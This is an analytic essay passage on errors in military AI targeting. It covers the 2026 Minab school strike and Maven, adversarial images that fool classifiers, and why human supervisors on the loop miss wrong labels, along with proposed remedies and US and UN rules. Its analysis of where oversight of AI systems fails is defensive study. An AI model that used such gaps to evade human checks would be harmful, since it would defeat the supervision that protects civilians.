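On the first day of the Iran war, 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit a primary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven had helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, so people soon suspected AI.

The published evidence points mainly to old data. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had based the coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school, Military Times reported in March 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst's note identifying the building as a school was missed because systems didn't communicate with each other.

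There is no published report that an image classifier labelled a picture of the school as a military building. If Maven processed an outdated record correctly, neither a better classifier nor a saliency map would have prevented the strike. A supervisor would have had little chance of recognizing the error from only coordinates and an old description, but might have noticed it immediately with the analyst's note or a recent picture.

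The time available for this decision is also unknown. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel and prepared targets long before the war. According to Military Times, one of the central questions was whether a human had verified the target.

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human mistakes. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

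These explanations can all be true. People may have entered old data and then relied on software that presented the result as a ready target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The change suggests that software could help catch such an error, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

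### Misclassification, bad data and false text

The table separates these incidents by kind of failure, a distinction that critics and defenders of military AI often don't make. It uses reported accounts where no official findings are available.

| Case | What went wrong | What people had in front of them | Time to decide | Could they recognize the error from this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Misclassification by fixed rules | Missile symbol, no IFF reply | About 1 minute | Hardly |
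| Vincennes | Crew misread correct data | Position, course and separate altitude readings | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, by comparing altitudes |
| Air Force recognizer | Misclassification from a new angle | About 90% confidence | None, as it was an experiment | Not from the confidence alone |
| Lavender | Misclassification of people, according to officers | A suspected militant, checked mainly for sex | About 20 seconds | Rarely |
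| Chinese ship | False text from a chatbot | Standard intelligence report | Unknown | Not without the underlying intelligence |
| Barisha | Civilians treated as a threat | A detected vehicle; the rest is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minab | Outdated data | Reportedly coordinates from an old record | Unknown | Not without newer information |

Broad criteria, an unfamiliar viewing angle and an old database are enough to explain the errors whose causes are known. None of these incidents is publicly known to have depended on a feature that humans cannot perceive. The Air Force recognizer's misclassifications most resemble those seen in the laboratory, but their likely cause was a visible change in how the sensor viewed the missiles.

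The list is also a biased sample, because it consists mostly of errors that supervisors failed to stop or stopped only at the last moment. If an analyst sees a tractor labelled "missile launcher" and deletes the label, the correction is unlikely to become news. Supervisors may catch many obvious inhuman errors that do not appear in the public record.

### Whether a hidden cause would come to light

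Before anyone could trace an attack to an imperceptible feature, four things would have to happen:

1. The military or an outside investigator would have to establish that the attack hit the wrong target.
2. They would have to learn that a classifier's label had contributed to it.
3. The military would need to have kept the original image and the same version of the classifier.
4. Somebody would have to test how small changes to the image affected the label, instead of settling for a more familiar explanation such as blur or a poor angle.

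The Tornado inquiry got past the first two steps easily. The victims were allies, both countries investigated, and the British team had the wreckage, a data recorder and witnesses from both sides. By contrast, after the attack near Barisha, the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the operation became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

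Such delays seem to be normal. According to Airwars, Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, but no US official said publicly until February 2024 that it had helped identify the targets of particular strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) points out that the number of strikes in which it was used is still classified. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. Fewer investigators and poorer records make even the first step less likely.

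Even a model's developer may not know whether the model was involved in a strike. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

The third and fourth steps become harder when several programs work in sequence. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes military targeting as a chain of algorithms whose flaws build on one another. If five programs are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all five will be right only 77% of the time. An investigator who sees only the final recommendation can't tell which program failed. For example, an image classifier might mislabel a truck,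 and a language model might then repeat the error in a convincing summary without the picture.

An invented example shows how little the lack of known cases proves. If each of the four steps has an even chance of happening, only 1 in 16 errors caused by an imperceptible feature will come to light. The chance that ten such errors all stay hidden is then

$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 52\%$$

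The true odds are unknown and could be much better or worse. Ten hidden cases are only a possibility, and old data or misread screens may well cause far more mistaken attacks. But investigators can point to an old record or a misread screen when they find one. To find an imperceptible feature, they would have to suspect the classifier and run experiments on it, and no public account of these attacks describes such a test.

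## The proposal to keep a human on the loop

A common proposal for military AI has machines find and label targets while people watch for mistakes. Its appeal is that a supervisor who rejects a wrong label in time can prevent an attack without knowing why the classifier got it wrong, which investigators may never learn. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this proposal in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and also explained where it would fail.

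### Danks's argument and its exceptions

Adversarial images take careful calculation to make, but Danks doubts that armed forces can assume they are unlikely outside a laboratory. Armed forces most want to send machines to places that are too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy controls the surroundings and has time to prepare an attack.

However, these attacks seldom fool people. Anyone can see that the turtle is not a rifle, and a driver still stops at a stop sign with tape on it. Danks therefore recommends keeping a human in or on the loop who can "(hopefully!)" recognize an attack and guide the system back to appropriate behaviour.

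In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) write that users generally cannot detect adversarial images, which seems to contradict this. But they also accept that such images don't fool people the way they fool neural networks. Both statements can be true, because a supervisor can reject the label "rifle" without noticing anything odd about the turtle's shell.

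Danks names three situations in which a person may be unable to help:

- Surveillance systems collect far more data than people could view, so programs sort much of it with nobody in the loop.
- Some sensors do part of the analysis themselves to save processing power and memory. They may pass on only unusual objects and discard the original image, so nobody can check the label against it.
- Even if the image is available, there may be no time to look at it.

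Danks's most extreme example is nuclear weapons. An attack on a classifier can be dangerous even if no AI controls the launch, because people may decide whether to launch based on sensor data that programs have already sorted. Danks worries more about leaders misunderstanding the situation than about attacks on the systems that make decisions.

He also considers requiring surveillance programs to explain their output in enough detail for a person to spot an attack. One of his objections is that allowing only explainable programs might limit how well they perform. That objection does not apply to saliency maps (heatmaps) such as Grad-CAM, because engineers can produce them for an existing classifier. But a heatmap is little use to a supervisor who has no image to compare it with or no time to look at it.

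### Four steps to catching an error

A supervisor catches a wrong label only if four things happen. The supervisor opens the image (O), can identify the object in it without the machine's help (I), correctly judges that the label is wrong (J) and acts on that judgement in time (A). The chance of catching the error is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(O)\cdot P(I \mid O)\cdot P(J \mid O, I)\cdot P(A \mid O, I, J)$$

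Each factor after the first is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. The table shows what happens to 100 wrong labels in an invented example.

| Step | Share that passes | Wrong labels remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor opens the image | 40% | 40 |
| Supervisor can identify the object | 80% | 32 |
| Supervisor judges the label correctly | 87.5% | 28 |
| Supervisor acts in time | 90% | about 25 |

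The supervisor judges 70% of the opened images correctly and acts on 90% of those judgements, but about 75 of the 100 errors still get through. Perfect judgement at the third step would raise the number caught only from 25 to 29. Opening every image would raise it to 63 if the other shares stayed the same.

A supervisor who opens more images has less time for each, and would probably judge a smaller share of them correctly. If opening twice as many reduced that share from 70% to 50%, the supervisor would catch 36 errors, which is still an improvement. But hasty judgement would also lead the supervisor to reject more correct labels.

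Danks's argument is strongest for the second and third steps, since people can name a turtle and see that "rifle" is wrong. His exceptions concern the other steps. People open fewer images when they have too much data or too little time, and they can't open any if the sensor discards them. Lack of time can also prevent a supervisor from acting on a correct judgement.

### An imperceptible cause gives no reason to look

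Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images and gets 100 wrong, and a supervisor has time to check 500. If the errors come from blurred or half-hidden objects, a program can sort the images by sharpness so that the supervisor starts with the worst. Those 500 might include 60 of the 100 errors. If the errors come from an imperceptible feature on objects in plain sight, the supervisor has no visible sign of which images to check, and a random 500 would contain about 5 errors.

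| Wrong labels remaining out of 100 | Blurred objects | Plain objects, imperceptible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Image opened | 60 | 5 |
| Object identifiable | 30 (50%) | 5 (100%) |
| Label judged correctly | 24 (80%) | 4.9 (98%) |
| Supervisor acts in time | about 22 (90%) | about 4 (90%) |

The imperceptible cause doesn't interfere with the last three steps. Anyone who opens the turtle image will almost certainly see the mistake. Yet in this example the supervisor catches about five times as many hard-to-judge errors as errors like the turtle, because there is a way to find the hard-to-judge ones.

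Sometimes the label gives a supervisor a reason to look at the image. A supervisor might open every image labelled "missile launcher", since those labels could lead to an attack, or check a "tank" that the map places in a lake. Supervisors who did this would find a tractor mislabelled as a launcher, but they would miss a launcher mislabelled as a tractor, because they have no reason to open an image labelled "tractor".

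If a human in the loop must view the picture before approving an attack, someone will look at the picture for nearly every proposed target, and inhuman errors become some of the easiest to catch. With a human on the loop, the system can act on a label when nobody has opened the picture. Keeping a person in the loop loses its advantage if that person approves targets from a list, as the officers who described Lavender reportedly did.

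### What lowers the chance at each step

Viewing 10,000 images for ten seconds each would take one supervisor almost 28 hours. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). More supervisors could view more images, but one reason to use a classifier is to need fewer people.

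A supervisor who opens an image can't always read it. Synthetic-aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, builds its pictures from radio echoes. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle, and grainy noise covers the whole picture. Infrared cameras show heat instead of colour, so a truck can look different depending on whether its engine has been running. Danks's argument depends on objects that anyone can recognize. If people can't tell what a radar image shows, the classifier's mistake isn't strictly an inhuman error, and the supervisor can't correct it, whatever its cause.

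People also tend to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

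Even rarer objects may be harder still to find. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

The supervisor's rare target is a wrong label among many right ones. In the luggage experiment, rarity reduced the share of tools found from 93% to 70%. If it reduced correct judgements in the invented example by the same proportion, the supervisor would catch about 19 errors instead of 25. The comparison is loose, because the volunteers had to find something hidden in clutter, while the turtle is obvious to anyone who looks. The effect probably matters more when one label is wrong among a hundred labelled vehicles in a satellite picture.

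Airports counter the effect by inserting digital images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A military system could similarly insert labels that its developers know are wrong, and tell supervisors afterwards which ones they missed. This would keep errors from becoming too rare and measure how many a supervisor catches. The system would have to remove every inserted label before anyone could act on it.

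Long periods of watching cause misses too. In an experiment for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A person on the loop does a similar job, especially when the system is usually right.

The machine's advice can lead a supervisor to misjudge a case they would have judged correctly alone, although West Point cadets gave up relatively few right answers this way. The last step, stopping the attack, depends on time and authority. Suppose a system fires 30 seconds after labelling a target, and a supervisor needs 5 seconds to open the image, 15 to judge it and 5 to stop the attack. The supervisor can handle one wrong label with 5 seconds to spare, but if two arrive together, the second attack will go ahead. With a human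 in the loop, the second attack would wait for approval.

### A heatmap and a harpoon

Some developers hope that heatmaps will help analysts judge difficult images. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work on a submarine. The team came from the German defence supplier HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

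In the proposal's scenario, a camera on a submarine's mast scans the horizon and finds three vessels. A classifier labels two of them civilian but is uncertain about the third, and a warning appears on the officer's screen. The officer clicks on it and sees separate heatmaps for the military and civilian labels. The front of the boat has raised the military score. The officer zooms in, sees a whaling harpoon there, identifies the vessel as a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

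The officer is invented, but the team ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. It gave 28% to "training ship", which the team treats as a rather civilian label, and 20% to the military label "patrol boat". The team made the heatmaps with RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and records how each label's score changes. The heatmaps highlighted the harpoon for the military label and the rigging for the civilian one.

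The diagnosis is plausible because a harpoon on the bow looks a little like a gun. It is also an easy case for a heatmap, since the cue is visible and has a name, and the team chose the picture. The classifier was trained on a database of fighting ships, which probably included no whaling ships.

The heatmap also did not reveal an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The classifier's top label was not military, and its low scores had already triggered a warning that showed the officer which image to open. The heatmap only suggested where to look in that image. If the classifier had labeled the boat a warship with 99% confidence, there would have been no warning, and the officer might never have asked for a heatmap.

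The paper includes no user study, so it doesn't show that officers with heatmaps would identify more ships correctly than officers who could simply zoom in. Earlier experiments with other kinds of pictures give reason to doubt that they would. In those experiments, heatmaps helped people suspect some errors but often didn't improve their judgement of what a picture showed.

McCoppin and colleagues built a prototype that would allow a more direct test. Users sort images into "poisoned" and "benign" using Grad-CAM maps, and the program learns from their answers. The team planned to study which explanations people find convincing and whether more robust ones improve performance, but their short paper gives no results from users. They also note that attackers can make heatmaps misleading.

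### Finding the images worth opening

Other remedies are meant to direct the supervisor to the right images or provide a better view. A second sensor can do both. In another scenario by Anneken and colleagues, a sensor high above a military camp detects a group of people approaching. The program can't determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer points a ground camera at them and sees children playing. This scenario is also untested, but a closer view does make a person easier to identify.

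Adding a different kind of sensor may also defeat an attack designed for the first. The turtle's colouring worked from many angles, so a second ordinary camera would probably lead to the same label. A radar doesn't detect colour, so the pattern would not affect it. If the camera's classifier labels the object a rifle and the radar shows a shape that doesn't match, the disagreement gives the supervisor a reason to look.

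A second classifier can raise the same kind of flag with fewer resources, even though neural networks share many of their errors. Suppose two classifiers each get 100 of 10,000 labels wrong, and 60 of their errors are identical. They will disagree on 80 images, 40 of which the first classifier got wrong. A supervisor who opened only those 80 would find 40% of the first classifier's errors, while 80 images chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. The other 60 errors would remain hidden because both classifiers agree on the wrong label.

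McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing a classifier's heatmap with a model's prediction of where people would look. A large difference could indicate an altered image or a faulty classifier. The comparison would probably not reveal the misclassification of the turtle, since the heatmap and the prediction would both center on the shell.

Developers can also add an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. One type measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training pictures. If such an alarm flagged 80 of the 100 mislabelled images and 5% of the 9,900 correctly labelled ones, the supervisor would have 575 images to open. Only about one in seven would be mislabelled, but at the rates in the first example, the supervisor would catch about 50 errors instead of 25.

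An alarm for images unlike the training data should help most with new types of vehicle, strange angles or bad weather. An adversarial pattern can give an image the features of the wrong class, which might place the turtle close to the training pictures of rifles and fail to trigger the alarm. Low confidence is no more reliable as a signal, since a classifier can be confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile recognizer was. Supervisors might also look less carefully at images without an alarm and miss errors they would have caught before.

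Engineers can look for weak spots before anyone uses the classifier. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a way to speed up this search at TNO, a Dutch research organization. The search is worthwhile because one classifier labelled military vehicles correctly in 81% and 88% of the images from two videos filmed in Ukraine, but in only 45% of those from a third.

Their method uses a vision-language model to convert each test picture x into a list of numbers, e_x, that represents its content. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. The main object tends to dominate, so the method subtracts the average list for all pictures of the same class c:

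$$r_x = e_x - \bar{e}_c$$

The remainder, r_x, mostly represents the surroundings. The method groups pictures with similar remainders, and a second model describes what each group has in common, such as "furniture", "lying down" and "indoors" for pictures of dogs. Engineers can then check whether the classifier makes more mistakes in some groups than in others.

Alblas and colleagues added blur, snow, rain and black bars to photographs of dogs, and the method picked out these changes. It grouped pictures of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The team concluded that the method could speed up human checks but not yet replace them.

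A supervisor could use a finding such as "often wrong in snow" to decide which images to open. But the descriptions can include only what the describing model can put into words, so they would omit an imperceptible feature. If that feature were common in one setting, engineers might notice the high error rate there and blame the setting.

### What the rules require of supervisors

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person in or on the loop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires the weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

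The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. It defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, including when the system fails. Several of its requirements bear on the supervisor's task:

- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
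- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement.
- Relevant staff must be able to examine and explain the technology and its data sources.
- Developers must test the system under realistic conditions and make any AI in it resilient to adversarial attacks.

None of this guarantees that a supervisor will see the image that the system labeled. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for supervisors to look or a minimum share of errors they must catch. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. As the Patriot case showed, a crew may have very little time in such conditions.

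The directive also doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so a surveillance program that only sorts images for analysts would seem to fall outside it, though Danks thought a human check would be hardest to provide for such programs.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would partly define it. Systems would have to let humans supervise and intervene, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The military would also have to record failures and near misses.

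Such records would help investigators diagnose errors, especially if they included the original images. A log of near misses would also record some of the mistakes that supervisors catch, which seldom become public. The Pentagon's budget request, however, would cut two-thirds of the funding for the testing office that the draft law relies on.

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, have produced a definition of autonomous weapons but no binding rule on human supervision. In September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

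In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that this definition may reach further than its drafters intended. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can do these things. Read literally, it could include a sensor or image-analysis program that might supply a target to an autonomous weapon. Such a program might then need a legal review as part of a weapon system, unlike the surveillance programs the US directive excludes.

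Critics found the text weaker on human control. Morales (2026) wrote in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that it defined the weapons but diluted control over them, and the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that phrases about human control had disappeared from the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

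In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the treaty's review conference that November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force." The conference did not authorize treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that requires consensus. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.
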